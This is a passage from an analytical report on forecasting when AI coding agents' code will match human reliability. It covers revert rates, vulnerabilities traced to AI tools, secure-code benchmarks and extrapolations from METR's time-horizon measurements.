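| *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* | Later bug fixes by the same author | One and two weeks | No clear difference |

Many of these results can be true together because they count different things. A developer who finds a fault in an agent's code can ask the agent to correct it, which is often quicker than reverting the change and starting again. The correction then appears in the history as a fix or an ordinary edit. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that agents made 69.6% of the fixes to their own pull requests. Such corrections would explain how agents' code can have a low revert rate and still need more bug fixes. They would also lower the census's tracing ratios, which count only fixes made by people.

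Short follow-up periods miss most changes to code. Among the lines that developers modified in *Will It Survive?*, half lasted about 40 days or longer, so a three-week study would have recorded fewer than half of the modifications. Agents' lines and human lines fared almost identically in the first 14 days, and the agents' advantage appeared only later. Faults that only users can find may take even longer to appear, since users must wait for a release.

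Much agent code also goes into young or obscure projects, where few people are likely to find its faults. Depending on the agent, 52% to 76% of the agent pull requests that Popescu and colleagues collected went to repositories with no stars, compared with 40.5% of the human ones. They balanced their churn sample by popularity, but two repositories with the same number of stars can differ greatly in age and in how many other programs depend on them. The owner of a personal project can rewrite everything in a weekend even if none of the code is faulty.

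AI agents and people also do different tasks. In the same projects, 55.4% of Claude Code's commits had messages that mentioned fixing bugs, compared with 41.8% of people's. Half of Codex's merged pull requests were merged within about 30 seconds of being opened. Popescu and colleagues suggest that Codex may get simpler work, or that developers may have already reviewed the code in Codex's own interface.

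Human review before merging affects every study in the table because it filters out faulty changes. Developers also rewrite some of the code they accept. In a sample of 325 merged pull requests from agents, Rahman and colleagues found that people and the agent had both made substantial changes in 21.8%, and that people had written all the substantial code in another 6.2%. Developers may check less as agents improve, so the failure rate of merged code could stay flat even as agents make fewer errors.

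### What a sound study would record

A sound study would begin when someone submits a change and record the project and its age, the type of task, the size of the change excluding copied or generated files, the evidence that an agent took part, and the submitter's experience. It would also save the first version and note what the author corrected in response to reviewers or automated checks. These records would make it possible to separate the agent's own error rate from the rate after people have helped.

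The study would follow every change for the same length of time after it is merged, ideally a year, and also report results at 90 days. It would record every full or partial revert and every later bug fix that touched the change or repaired something it broke elsewhere, along with who made the repair and how long it took. Tracing could find most of the candidate faults, but reviewers who don't know who wrote the original code would have to read a random sample of them and decide what caused each one. They should also read a sample of ordinary edits and of changes that nobody has touched since, to estimate how many faults tracing missed.

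The study would match agents and people as recommended earlier for merge rates. Each change would count once, whatever its length, and the error margins would account for changes that come from the same project. Because reasonable analyses can reach opposite answers, the researchers would choose their main analysis before seeing the outcomes and also publish the results of the alternatives.

Randomly assigning tasks to agents or people would control for differences in difficulty, but METR has already had trouble finding developers who will work without AI. A project could more easily choose at random which agent changes a person reviews before the merge, perhaps starting with parts of the code where a fault would do little harm. Following the reviewed and unreviewed changes for a year would show how many faults human review stops.

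## Counting security vulnerabilities in AI-written code

A vulnerability is a fault that an attacker can exploit, for example to read private data or take over a server. It can stay hidden longer than most faults because the software works normally for everyone who isn't attacking it. People usually find vulnerabilities by looking for them, so the number found depends on where and how hard they look as well as on code quality.

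### From a flaw to a catalogue entry

Someone who finds a vulnerability in an open-source project normally tells the maintainers privately, so they can write a fix before attackers learn of it. The maintainers or the finder then request a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, from a CVE Numbering Authority, an organisation entitled to issue them. GitHub is one such authority, and the Linux kernel has its own. When the fix is ready, the project publishes it with an advisory that describes the flaw and lists the affected versions. For example, CVE-2026-33890 is the entry for a flaw in a program called MyTube that let an attacker use passkey registration to gain administrator powers without logging in.

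*Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) explains that GitHub's reviewed advisories record the severity and type of each weakness and often link to the commit that fixed it. The study searches those commits for traces of AI agents. A trace suggests that an agent helped fix the flaw, but it is not evidence of who introduced it.

The CVE catalogue is uneven because many vulnerabilities never get an identifier and some authorities issue them more readily than others. The kernel's authority alone had issued 19,202 records by 26 November 2026, according to *Security Fix Dynamics* (2026). A project that requests a CVE for every fix with a possible security effect will look less secure than one that fixes the same bugs without requesting CVEs.

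### Tracing a vulnerability back to an AI tool

Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* publicly tracks vulnerabilities that AI tools introduced. Its name refers to vibe coding, which means describing a program to an AI and accepting the code with little or no review.

The tracker downloads advisories from several public databases. It looks for the commit that fixed each flaw by following links in the advisory or the US National Vulnerability Database, or, if those fail, by searching GitHub. A language model uses the fix to identify the vulnerability and the relevant files. The tracker runs `git blame` on those files, as in the bug-fix tracing described earlier, to find the commits that last touched the faulty lines, and checks each commit for the signatures of 40 AI tools. Finally, the model assesses whether each commit with an AI signature introduced the vulnerability, and the tracker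 drops those the model rates as unrelated or unlikely causes.

This last check should clear an agent that only renamed a variable in a line that was already faulty, but it can't find agent-written flaws that `git blame` attributes to people. If an agent writes a faulty line and a person later renames a variable in it, `git blame` points to the person, and the model never examines the agent's commit. Like other bug-fix tracing, the method also works poorly on fixes that only add new lines, such as adding a missing security check. The limitations listed by Vibe Security Radar include tools that leave no signature, flaws without a public fix, and borderline cases that the model may misjudge.

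### The counts so far

The tracker's records begin in May 2025. It found about 18 cases in 2025, then six in January 2026, 15 in February and 35 in March, according to Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* and Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*. Of these 74 cases, 14 were critical and 25 were high-severity. The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure* reports that the 74 came from 43,849 advisories analysed up to 20 March. Claude Code wrote the faulty code in 27 of the 35 March cases, GitHub Copilot in four, Devin in two, and Cursor and a tool called Aether in one each.

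The dashboard's coverage ends on 24 March, when the tracker had 78 cases among 46,831 advisories. It had added almost 3,000 advisories in four days, more than five times its previous average rate, so it was probably also processing older ones. Monthly counts from a tracker that is still expanding its sources are weak evidence of a trend. The counts also predate every model released since the spring.

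The cases come disproportionately from young projects. Five of the ten newest entries on the dashboard concerned OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that people can control through chat apps. Only one concerned a long-established component that much other software depends on, the encryption library wolfSSL. The count is therefore a poor guide to how agents perform in the kind of project this forecast is about.

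### A lower bound

Hanqing Zhao, who founded the tracker, told The Register that the 74 cases are a lower bound and that nobody should read them as a ratio. The tracker could not detect AI involvement in the remaining advisories, but AI may still have written some of that code. His main example is OpenClaw, which has more than 300 advisories and relies heavily on vibe coding. Its developers have removed most of the AI traces, so the tracker can confirm only about 20 cases. Based on projects like this, he estimates that the true number is five to ten times the number detected, or roughly 400 to 700.

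That estimate depends heavily on OpenClaw. If AI wrote the faulty code in all 300 of its advisories, the project would account for 43% to 75% of the estimated total. The multiplier may be much smaller for projects whose developers leave signatures in place, and could be larger for tools that never sign anything.

Zhao also argues that the low count can't mean AI code is safer. Claude Code alone appears in more than 4% of public commits on GitHub, so if AI had caused only 74 of about 50,000 vulnerabilities, its code would be "orders of magnitude safer" than human code, which he doesn't find credible. He is right about the blind spots, but the count can't confirm his conclusion, which rests on what he finds plausible.

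### The tempting ratio

A forecaster with these figures will be tempted to compare AI's share of vulnerabilities with its share of code. To do this, let *v* be the share of traceable vulnerabilities that came from AI code and *c* the share of commits that AI wrote. The number of vulnerabilities per AI commit, divided by the number per human commit, is

*R* = [*v* / (1 − *v*)] / [*c* / (1 − *c*)]

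An *R* of 1 means AI and human commits are equally likely to introduce a vulnerability, and a lower value means AI commits are less likely to introduce one.

The denominator for *v* should include only the advisories that the tracker could trace. On 24 March, the tracker had a known fix for 24% of the 46,831 advisories, or about 11,240. Dividing the 78 cases by that number gives a *v* of 0.7%. With *c* at 4%, *R* is 0.17, so AI commits appear about six times safer than human ones.

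If the true number of cases is 400, *v* rises to 3.6% and *R* to 0.89, close to parity. If it is 700, *v* is 6.2% and *R* is 1.6, so AI commits would be 60% more likely than human commits to introduce a vulnerability. The data are therefore consistent with AI code being much safer than human code, about as safe, or clearly worse.

Even this calculation assumes that all the estimated cases are traceable. Zhao's estimate covers the whole open-source ecosystem, and some of the missing cases probably belong to the 76% of advisories without a known fix. If the estimated cases were spread evenly over all 46,831 advisories, AI's share would be only 0.9% to 1.5%. The 4% figure also has problems because it counts commits from a single tool, including many in small projects that nobody checks for vulnerabilities.

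### The delay between writing and discovery

The ratio also compares vulnerabilities found in a given year with code written in that year, although most of the flaws were older. *What Happens When We Fuzz?* (2023) cites a large study by Li and Paxson, who measured the time from the commit that introduced a security bug to the commit that fixed it. The median of the project medians was 438 days. *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021), GitHub's analysis of its own data, reports that a vulnerability typically went undetected for 218 weeks, just over four years, and then took another 4.4 weeks to fix. GitHub's figure is probably too high, because advisories often list every version before the fix as affected, even if the earliest ones did not have the flaw.

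A simple model shows how much the delay matters. It assumes that developers introduce flaws at a steady rate and that each undiscovered flaw has the same chance of discovery every day. If half are found within *m* days, the share of newly discovered flaws that are less than a year old is

*F* = 1 − 2^(−365/*m*)

*F* is 44% for a median of 438 days and 15% for a median of 218 weeks. If AI wrote 4% of commits over the past year and none before, its share of the code that produced this year's discoveries is only 4% of *F*, or 1.8% for the shorter median and 0.6% for the longer. Using those shares for *c* gives the following values of *R*.

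| True number of AI cases | Share of traceable advisories | *R* ignoring delay | *R* with a median delay of 438 days | *R* with a median delay of 218 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78 | 0.7% | 0.17 | 0.39 | 1.1 |
| 400 | 3.6% | 0.89 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| 700 | 6.2% | 1.6 | 3.7 | 11 |

Estimates of the risk of AI commits range from six times safer to eleven times more dangerous than human commits. If we assume the longer delay before flaws are found, even the 78 confirmed cases are about what we would expect if AI and human commits were equally risky. AI code may have been too new for people to have found most of its flaws, which could explain the low count without any hidden AI code.

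The model is crude. AI's share was below 4% for much of that year, which would raise *R* further. AI tools other than Claude Code were writing commits, which would lower it. Security researchers may also pay attention to young projects much sooner than the model assumes, as they did with OpenClaw.

The delay also lowers counts for recent code. By early December 2026, people will have found only about 35% of the flaws in code from early March if the median delay is 438 days, and about 12% if it is 218 weeks. AI's share of commits has been rising, so its code is younger on average than human code, and a count that ignores age will make it look safer than it is. This effect fades as the code gets older, so AI's share of new CVEs could keep rising for years even if agents have stopped introducing more flaws than people do.

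### Laboratory tests of secure code

Benchmarks avoid the delay because researchers already know which flaw to look for. Most start from a vulnerability that a project has fixed. The researchers remove the affected code, ask an agent to rewrite it from a description that doesn't mention security, and run hidden tests that check whether the new code works and whether it withstands attack.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, built the SusVibes benchmark this way from 186 feature requests to Python projects. The best of the 12 combinations of model and agent framework they tried, SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet, produced working code for 57% of the tasks, but code that was both working and secure for only 11.8%. About four out of five working solutions therefore had a vulnerability.

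*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 450 tasks in seven languages. Each of 150 vulnerabilities was used for three tasks, in which the agent had to fill in a function, write a whole file, or rebuild a larger part of the project. Six models produced working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of tasks, but the best of them, Claude Fable 5, produced code that was both correct and secure for 25.1%.

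One of the failures came despite careful work. An agent running Kimi K3 had to rebuild a Java service that imports archives of settings in YAML, a text format for data. It read 11 other files, wrote its own tests and fixed an edge case that they exposed. Its code passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests, because it read the YAML with the library's default loader. With that loader, an attacker can upload a file that makes the program create objects from Java classes the attacker chooses. The agent had not thought of this danger, so its own tests did not check for it. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the library's safe loader and passed.

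Performance varied greatly by type of flaw. Pooled over the six models, 34.3% of attempts at memory-safety tasks, where the defence is usually a local check on data size or validity, were both correct and secure. The figure was 2.4% for server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a server fetch an address the attacker chooses, and 0.7% for information exposure. For these two flaws, the agent has to work out a policy that the task doesn't state, such as which addresses a server should refuse to contact.

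AI-written code contains vulnerabilities partly because prompts don't ask for security. Wu and colleagues reran four models with one extra sentence asking for code free of plausible vulnerabilities. The share of tasks solved both correctly and securely rose by 15.6 to 21.5 percentage points for three of them, but by only 1.1 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. With the added sentence, about 53% of GPT-5.6 Sol's working solutions were secure, up from 28%. The sentence barely helped with request forgery and information exposure. Maintainers can easily add such a sentence to a project's instructions for agents, so the scores without it probably understate what agents can do in a well-run project.

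### Why the scores don't show that people do better

Both benchmarks include only tasks where a human developer wrote working code that contained a vulnerability, so the original developers would score zero. An agent's score of 25% therefore doesn't show whether it is better or worse than human developers.

Suppose that regular contributors write 95 of 100 security-sensitive features safely, and a benchmark keeps only the other five. An agent that gets 25% of those five right and 80% of the remaining 95 would beat the contributors on the benchmark, but it would write only about 77 of the 100 features securely, compared with their 95. To compare the two fairly, researchers would have to include features that people got right the first time, or ask other developers to attempt the same tasks. Wu and colleagues also favoured the hardest vulnerabilities, so their scores don't estimate how often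 ordinary AI code is insecure.

The few direct comparisons are narrow. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reviews a user study by Perry and colleagues in which people with an early AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, and were more likely to believe it was secure. In the comparison of human and AI functions described earlier, Improta and colleagues found that the extra vulnerabilities in AI code were concentrated in a few weakness types. If that holds for current agents, projects could catch much of the excess with a few targeted checks. But most of the models in that comparison were old, and they were given only one function at a time.

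Benchmark scores can also be distorted when models recall existing code. On SWE-bench, a model that remembers the golden patch gets an undeserved pass. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol often reproduced a project's original code from memory, including the vulnerability, and Claude Fable 5 did so even more. A low score can therefore come partly from memorised human mistakes. An agent could also copy vulnerabilities when it writes similar code elsewhere, but the benchmark probably overstates this risk because it asks for exactly the code that the model has seen.

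### Do newer models write safer code?

Kadam ran thirteen current models on the same benchmarks and found that the models that solved more programming problems also wrote safer code. On BaxBench, in which models write a complete web backend that is then attacked, the smaller open-weight models produced a working and secure program 26% to 33% of the time. The rate was 40% to 52% for the leading open-weight models and 56% to 59% for the leading closed ones. The correlation with general programming ability was 0.97.

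Some of that correlation is automatic, because a program has to work before it can count as working and secure. But warnings from security scanners per thousand lines of code also fell as ability rose, with a correlation of −0.97, and that measure does not depend on passing tests. The models differ in size as well as age, so this is good evidence that more capable models write safer code but only indirect evidence about the rate of improvement over time.

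The gap between working and secure code has closed much more slowly. In Kadam's test on SusVibes, the leading models' pass rates were 38 to 44 percentage points higher on functional tests than on security tests. The gap was about 45 points for Claude 4 Sonnet in the original study. Security can still improve while the gap barely changes. If a model went from 57% working and 12% secure to 85% working and 44% secure (invented figures for the newer model), the gap would shrink by only four points, but the secure share of working solutions would rise from 21% to 52%. That share is therefore a better measure for forecasting than the gap.

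Results from Veracode, which sells tools for finding insecure code, are gloomier. *AI-generated code security has stalled at 56%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company tracked more than 100 models for a year and that their average security pass rate stayed at 56%. By the end of October, *AI-generated code is still frequently failing security checks* (Fadilpašić, 2026) described slow progress, with Claude and GPT-6 models in the lead. An average over so many models can stay flat while the best ones improve, and Veracode benefits when customers worry about AI code. The academic results, which come from tests that attack running programs, deserve more weight.

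The security of an agent's code also depends on the code already in the project. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave agents identical tasks and changed only the existing code around them. In 20 tasks from real C and C++ projects, the agent had to fill in a function where a known memory error once occurred. Similar code elsewhere in the project contained the necessary safety check in one version and lacked it in the other. The insecure version lowered the share of secure solutions for all five models, by 35.4 percentage points on average. GPT-5.6 Sol's share fell from 91% to 42%. The newest models tested, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, were also affected.

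When the agents wrote separate web applications next to existing ones, the share of correct and secure results fell by only 3.4 points on average if the existing applications were insecure, and rose by 4.4 if they were secure. Telling an agent to follow the project's style strengthened both effects. For GLM 5.3, that instruction doubled the drop caused by insecure applications, from 4.5 to 9 points. Maintainers who require patches to follow the project's conventions therefore face a trade-off, since an agent that copies those conventions closely may also copy the project's mistakes. Sun and colleagues didn't test human contributors, who also copy nearby code.

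When asked to review their own insecure C and C++ code, the agents identified the vulnerability 69.9% of the time. A separate security review by the same agent could therefore stop many of these flaws, and better review may reduce vulnerabilities in merged code sooner than better code generation does.

### AI bug hunting changes the human baseline

The same ability lets agents find flaws in old code, and Sun and colleagues cite benchmarks that show models getting better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities in real software. If an AI audit finds two critical flaws in a widely used program that people wrote decades ago, counting vulnerabilities by disclosure date makes human code look worse in the year of the audit, although the flaws are much older.

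Suppose people find 100 new CVEs a year in a group of projects' human-written code and 20 a year in their AI-written code. The AI-written code accounts for 20 of 120 new CVEs, or 17%. If AI audits then double the CVEs found in the human-written code to 200 a year, that share drops to 20 of 220, or 9%. A forecaster could mistake the drop for an improvement in AI-written code, even though the AI tools write code the same way as before.

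The effect later reverses. If audits find 20% of the remaining old flaws each year instead of 10%, and nobody adds new ones, the yearly count for human code starts at 200 instead of 100. By the seventh year, the count is lower than it would have been without the audits because so few flaws remain. AI's share of new CVEs would then rise, again for reasons unrelated to the quality of its code. Audits could also target AI-written projects first, since young code with little review is an attractive target, which would make AI code look worse from the start.

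Audits also shorten the time that flaws stay hidden, so the lifetimes measured in 2017 and 2020 may already be too long for projects that people now scan with AI. Correcting recent counts with those lifetimes would then overestimate how many flaws remain undiscovered in AI code.

Grouping vulnerabilities by the date the faulty code was written removes part of the distortion. The Linux kernel is a good starting point because its CVE records identify the commit that introduced each bug, so researchers don't have to guess with `git blame`. *Security Fix Dynamics* uses those records to measure the age of the bugs behind 18,726 fixes from 2021 to 2026. It also warns that the kernel's CVE authority sometimes assigns a CVE after the fix has gone out, so the most recent quarter may be undercounted. A forecaster could combine the records with traces of AI use in the introducing commits to compare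 human and AI commits of the same age.

Even that comparison requires equal scrutiny of both kinds of code. The cleanest approach is to take human and AI changes from the same projects and months, run the same auditing tools on all of them with the same time limit, and have people who don't know whether a human or an AI wrote the code confirm each finding. The result would cover only flaws that the tools can find, and the tools may be better at detecting typical AI mistakes than typical human ones, or vice versa. Planting known flaws of both kinds in a sample of the code would show how often the tools miss each.

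## Extrapolating from measurements to a date

Revert rates, merge records and vulnerability counts describe how agents' code fared at particular times, mostly in 2025 and early 2026. Forecasting a date also requires a rate of change, and most of those measures have only one or two usable data points. Forecasters therefore tend to use the trend in METR's time horizon instead, because it has a longer history than any of those measures.

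### What the time horizon measures

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that an agent completes with a stated probability. METR paid skilled programmers to attempt each task and took the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. Where too few succeeded, an expert estimated the time. Each model then attempted every task several times, and a program marked each attempt as a success or a failure. METR fitted a curve to the results:

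*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*β*)

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a human takes to do the task, and *h* is the 50% horizon. The slope, *β*, sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

METR first estimated that the horizon doubled about every seven months. The blog post *METR Time Horizons* put the doubling time for models released since 2024 at about 3.5 months, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives four months. The calculations below use 3.6 months.

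*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America, progress on some abilities is still exponential, but models are weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

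Training probably explains part of this. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, works best when a program can check the result immediately. Epoch AI also found that the recent acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that it may not extend to work that is harder to check. Feedback in maintained projects is slow. The plugin failure that undid pytest's one-line fix came to light only after a release, and no test could have provided a reward for avoiding it. The coding trend may therefore overstate how fast agents are improving at avoiding the problems that get merged code reverted.

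### Why the 50% horizon says little about reliability

Two agents with the same 50% horizon can differ greatly on shorter tasks. Suppose both have a horizon of 12 hours and attempt a task that takes a person one hour. An agent with a slope of 2 fails 0.7% of the time, while one with a slope of 1 fails 8% of the time. METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 imply a slope of about 0.6 and a failure rate of 19%.

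AI models can complete many very long tasks occasionally, but far fewer reliably. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) counts 19 tasks in METR's suite that would take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, but only four reliably.

Failures also cluster on particular tasks. METR found that, among tasks close to its horizon, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same pattern across 26 models. When a model attempted the same task repeatedly, its attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if attempts were independent. Running an agent again on a task it has failed is therefore less useful than the 50% figure suggests, but a maintainer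 who learned which kinds of task it always solves could get far better results than the average.

The horizon also doesn't account for human failures, because METR times only the people who succeed. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes comparing models with how often METR's human testers completed each task, and suggests that models will reach human level in roughly 2026 or 2027. This comparison is closer to the definition of parity used here, but METR gives the human success rates little weight because the testers had poor incentives to finish long tasks.

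### Calculating a 99% horizon

In the census of agent traces, maintainers reverted between 0.9% and 1.6% of human commits, so a forecaster might want to know the length of task that agents complete 99% of the time. METR doesn't publish this figure, but its formula gives a horizon at any probability:

horizon at *p* = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/*β*)

METR's February 2026 time horizons for Opus 4.6 were 14.5 hours at 50% success and 1 hour 3 minutes at 80%. At 80% the term in brackets is 1/4, so 4^(1/*β*) equals 14.5 divided by 1.05, or 13.8, which makes 1/*β* about 1.89. At 99% the term is 1/99, which raised to the power 1.89 is about 1/6,000, so the 99% horizon is about 9 seconds. Going from 9 seconds to one hour takes 8.7 doublings, or 31 months at 3.6 months each, which points to September 2028.

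In March, METR corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered the 50% horizon to 11 hours 59 minutes and raised the 80% horizon to about 1 hour 10 minutes. In a note that month, METR (2026) also fitted other curves to the same data. The table shows the calculation for four of these fits, using METR's rounded figures.

| Fit for Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Months until it reaches one hour |
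|---|---|---|---|---|
| February figures | 14 h 30 min | 1 h 3 min | 9 seconds | 31 |
| Corrected figures | 11 h 59 min | 1 h 10 min | 19 seconds | 27 |
| Weibull curve, which treats failure like a death in a survival study | 11 h 10 min | 1 h 8 min | 8 seconds | 32 |
| Success capped at 99.5% | 11 h 13 min | 1 h 17 min | 11 seconds | 30 |
| Same slope for every model | 8 h 21 min | 1 h 36 min | 2 minutes | 17 |

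The last row has the lowest 50% horizon and by far the earliest date, July 2027. It also predicted held-out results best in METR's comparison. On the corrected figures, the trend would have raised the 99% horizon from 19 seconds in February to about two minutes by December 2026.

### Testing the assumptions

The calculation assumes that the slope stays the same as the horizon grows. METR's August 2025 figures for GPT-5 were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80% (quoted in tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). The same formula gives GPT-5 a 99% horizon of 29 seconds, longer than the corrected 19 seconds for Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 was better on both published measures, so it is unlikely to have been less reliable on very short tasks. METR changed its task suite between the two measurements, which may explain some of the difference.

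A few surprising failures on easy tasks can do the same thing by flattening the curve, which lengthens the 50% horizon and shortens the horizons at higher success rates. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, and its 80% horizon almost doubled. Readers of *METR Time Horizons* noticed that recent gains looked much smaller at 80% than at 50%. If that continues, the 99% horizon will take longer than 3.6 months to double.

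Flawed tasks are a bigger obstacle. In a January note, METR (2026) explained that if a benchmark's faults kept every score at or below 98%, every model's estimated 99% horizon would be zero, however good the models became. Measuring a 99% horizon requires a benchmark in which far fewer than 1% of the tasks are unfair or wrongly marked. OpenAI judged 16% of SWE-bench Verified to be flawed, which suggests how hard that would be.

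The intervals are also wide. Cotra gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6. The upper end is 12 times the lower, or 3.6 doublings, which alone spreads the date over 13 months. METR has warned since May that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human task times. A systematic error in them could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

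In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian questioned METR's assumption that task difficulty rises by the same amount each time the human time doubles. They estimated the relationship from the data instead and found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. Their estimates were better than the standard ones on all 12 of their measures of predictive accuracy.

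The path from 19 seconds to one hour includes that flat stretch, from 2 to 30 minutes. At 3.6 months per doubling, crossing it takes 14 months, but agents might do so much faster. Outside it the curve is steeper than METR assumes, so the part of the path up to 2 minutes would take longer. Nguyen and Fithian also see no reason why tasks longer than 30 hours, which the suite lacks, should follow the pattern of shorter ones. They do not dispute the exponential trend. Their estimates of each model's general ability, once rescaled, almost match METR's horizons, so the series measures progress better than it measures task length in hours.

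Evidence from work inside AI companies is less encouraging than METR's trend. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses data from Google and from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) to compare the companies' 80% horizons on real tasks with a METR-style figure of 26.7 hours for September. Naam reports that this figure is 133 times OpenAI's horizon and 177 times Google's, which implies horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. He reconstructed the 26.7 hours from a general index of AI capability, not from a METR measurement, and the ratios fell to 33 and 41 when he matched the models. Staff may also give agents tasks that nobody could complete as described, which would shorten the measured horizon.

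*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports further OpenAI results, in which agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help and failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs trained models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of employees. These tests are closer to work on a maintained project than METR's suite is, because their tasks are messy and depend on context.

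Progress could also speed up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) studied how much AI is speeding up its own development, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports METR's central estimate that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. If the horizon's doubling time halved to 1.8 months, the 27 months in the corrected row would become 14.

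The 99% calculation is therefore too fragile to give a date for parity, and its most useful result is a rate of improvement. With the corrected slope, each doubling of the horizon multiplies the odds of success on a task of any fixed length by about 1.5. At 3.6 months per doubling, the odds improve about fourfold a year, so when failures are rare, the failure rate halves roughly every six months. This estimate doesn't require guessing what happens at 99%, but it still assumes a constant slope and tasks that a program can grade.

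### How the choice of curve sets the date

Suppose an agent's merge rate is 50% one year and 60% the next. A straight line through the two points rises ten percentage points a year and reaches 95% four and a half years after the first measurement. It reaches 100% six months later and keeps rising, which is impossible for a merge rate.

The usual remedy is to fit the line to the log-odds, the logarithm of the success rate divided by the failure rate. The log-odds are 0 at a 50% success rate, 0.405 at 60% and 2.944 at 95%. If they rise by 0.405 a year, they take about 7.3 years to go from 0 to 2.944. It is also reasonable to assume that the failure rate falls by the same proportion each year. It fell by a fifth, from 50% to 40%, and at that pace would take 10.3 years to fall from 50% to 5%.

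| Years after the first point | Straight line | Straight line in log-odds | Failures fall by a fifth each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 70% | 69% | 68% |
| 3 | 80% | 77% | 74% |
| 4 | 90% | 84% | 80% |
| Date of reaching 95% | 4.5 years | 7.3 years | 10.3 years |

A third yearly measurement would hardly help to choose between these curves, because their predictions for it differ by only two points, while sampling error alone is about four points either way with 500 changes a year. Error in the first two rates matters even more. With 500 changes behind each, the true gain between them could be anywhere from 4 to 16 points, so even the straight line could reach 95% in as few as 3 years or as many as 11.

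The three curves give closer dates for a lower target. In mid-2025, projects in the AIDev data merged about 83% of human pull requests. The curves reach 83% after 3.3, 3.9 and 4.8 years, a spread of 1.5 years instead of 5.8. Parity with humans is therefore easier to date than near-perfection, if the forecaster has measured the human rate.

### How past forecasts fared

*AI 2027*, a widely read scenario published in April 2025, predicted very rapid progress towards superhuman AI. According to a commenter on tdo's post, it needed a SWE-bench score of 85% by the end of August 2025. The best score was about 64% when the scenario was published and about 75% at the time of the comment that August. The leading score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9% in February 2026 and 88.6% by May, so the forecast was six to nine months early. The scenario's faster curve also showed an 80% time horizon of four hours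 by the end of 2025, but Opus 4.6's was about 1 hour 10 minutes in February 2026.

ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen reasonable arguments for a 50% horizon of eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes. The doubling time that year was about 135 days, faster than the historical 210 but not the leap that he had thought possible. Opus 4.6 passed eight hours six months later, according to METR's central estimate.

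Forecasts made in early 2026, by contrast, were mostly too low. On 14 January, Cotra's median forecast for the best 50% horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. The best model at the time had a horizon of about five hours. Within weeks, METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. That was still below her median, but by early March she no longer found it plausible that agents would fail half of all 24-hour tasks at the end of the year, and she guessed a horizon of more than 100 hours instead.

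*METR Time Horizons* also expected a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, but METR's November update shows no sign of one on tasks that programs can check. The largest forecasting error was on tasks that models must solve without writing out their reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, researchers had predicted that the time horizon for these tasks would pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Months later, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimated that the model's horizon was probably 15 to 40 minutes.

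These few well-known cases can't show how accurate such forecasts usually are. The forecasts all concerned clean, automatically scored measures, and still missed by half a year to several years. In 2025 the error came from expecting an acceleration too soon, and in 2026 from trusting the existing trend. A forecast about reverts has less data behind it, so it should have a wider range than any of these had.

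### A worked forecast

As defined earlier, the date to forecast is the first half-year from January 2027 on in which agents' merged changes pass the half-point test on reverts, provided they pass it again in the next half-year.

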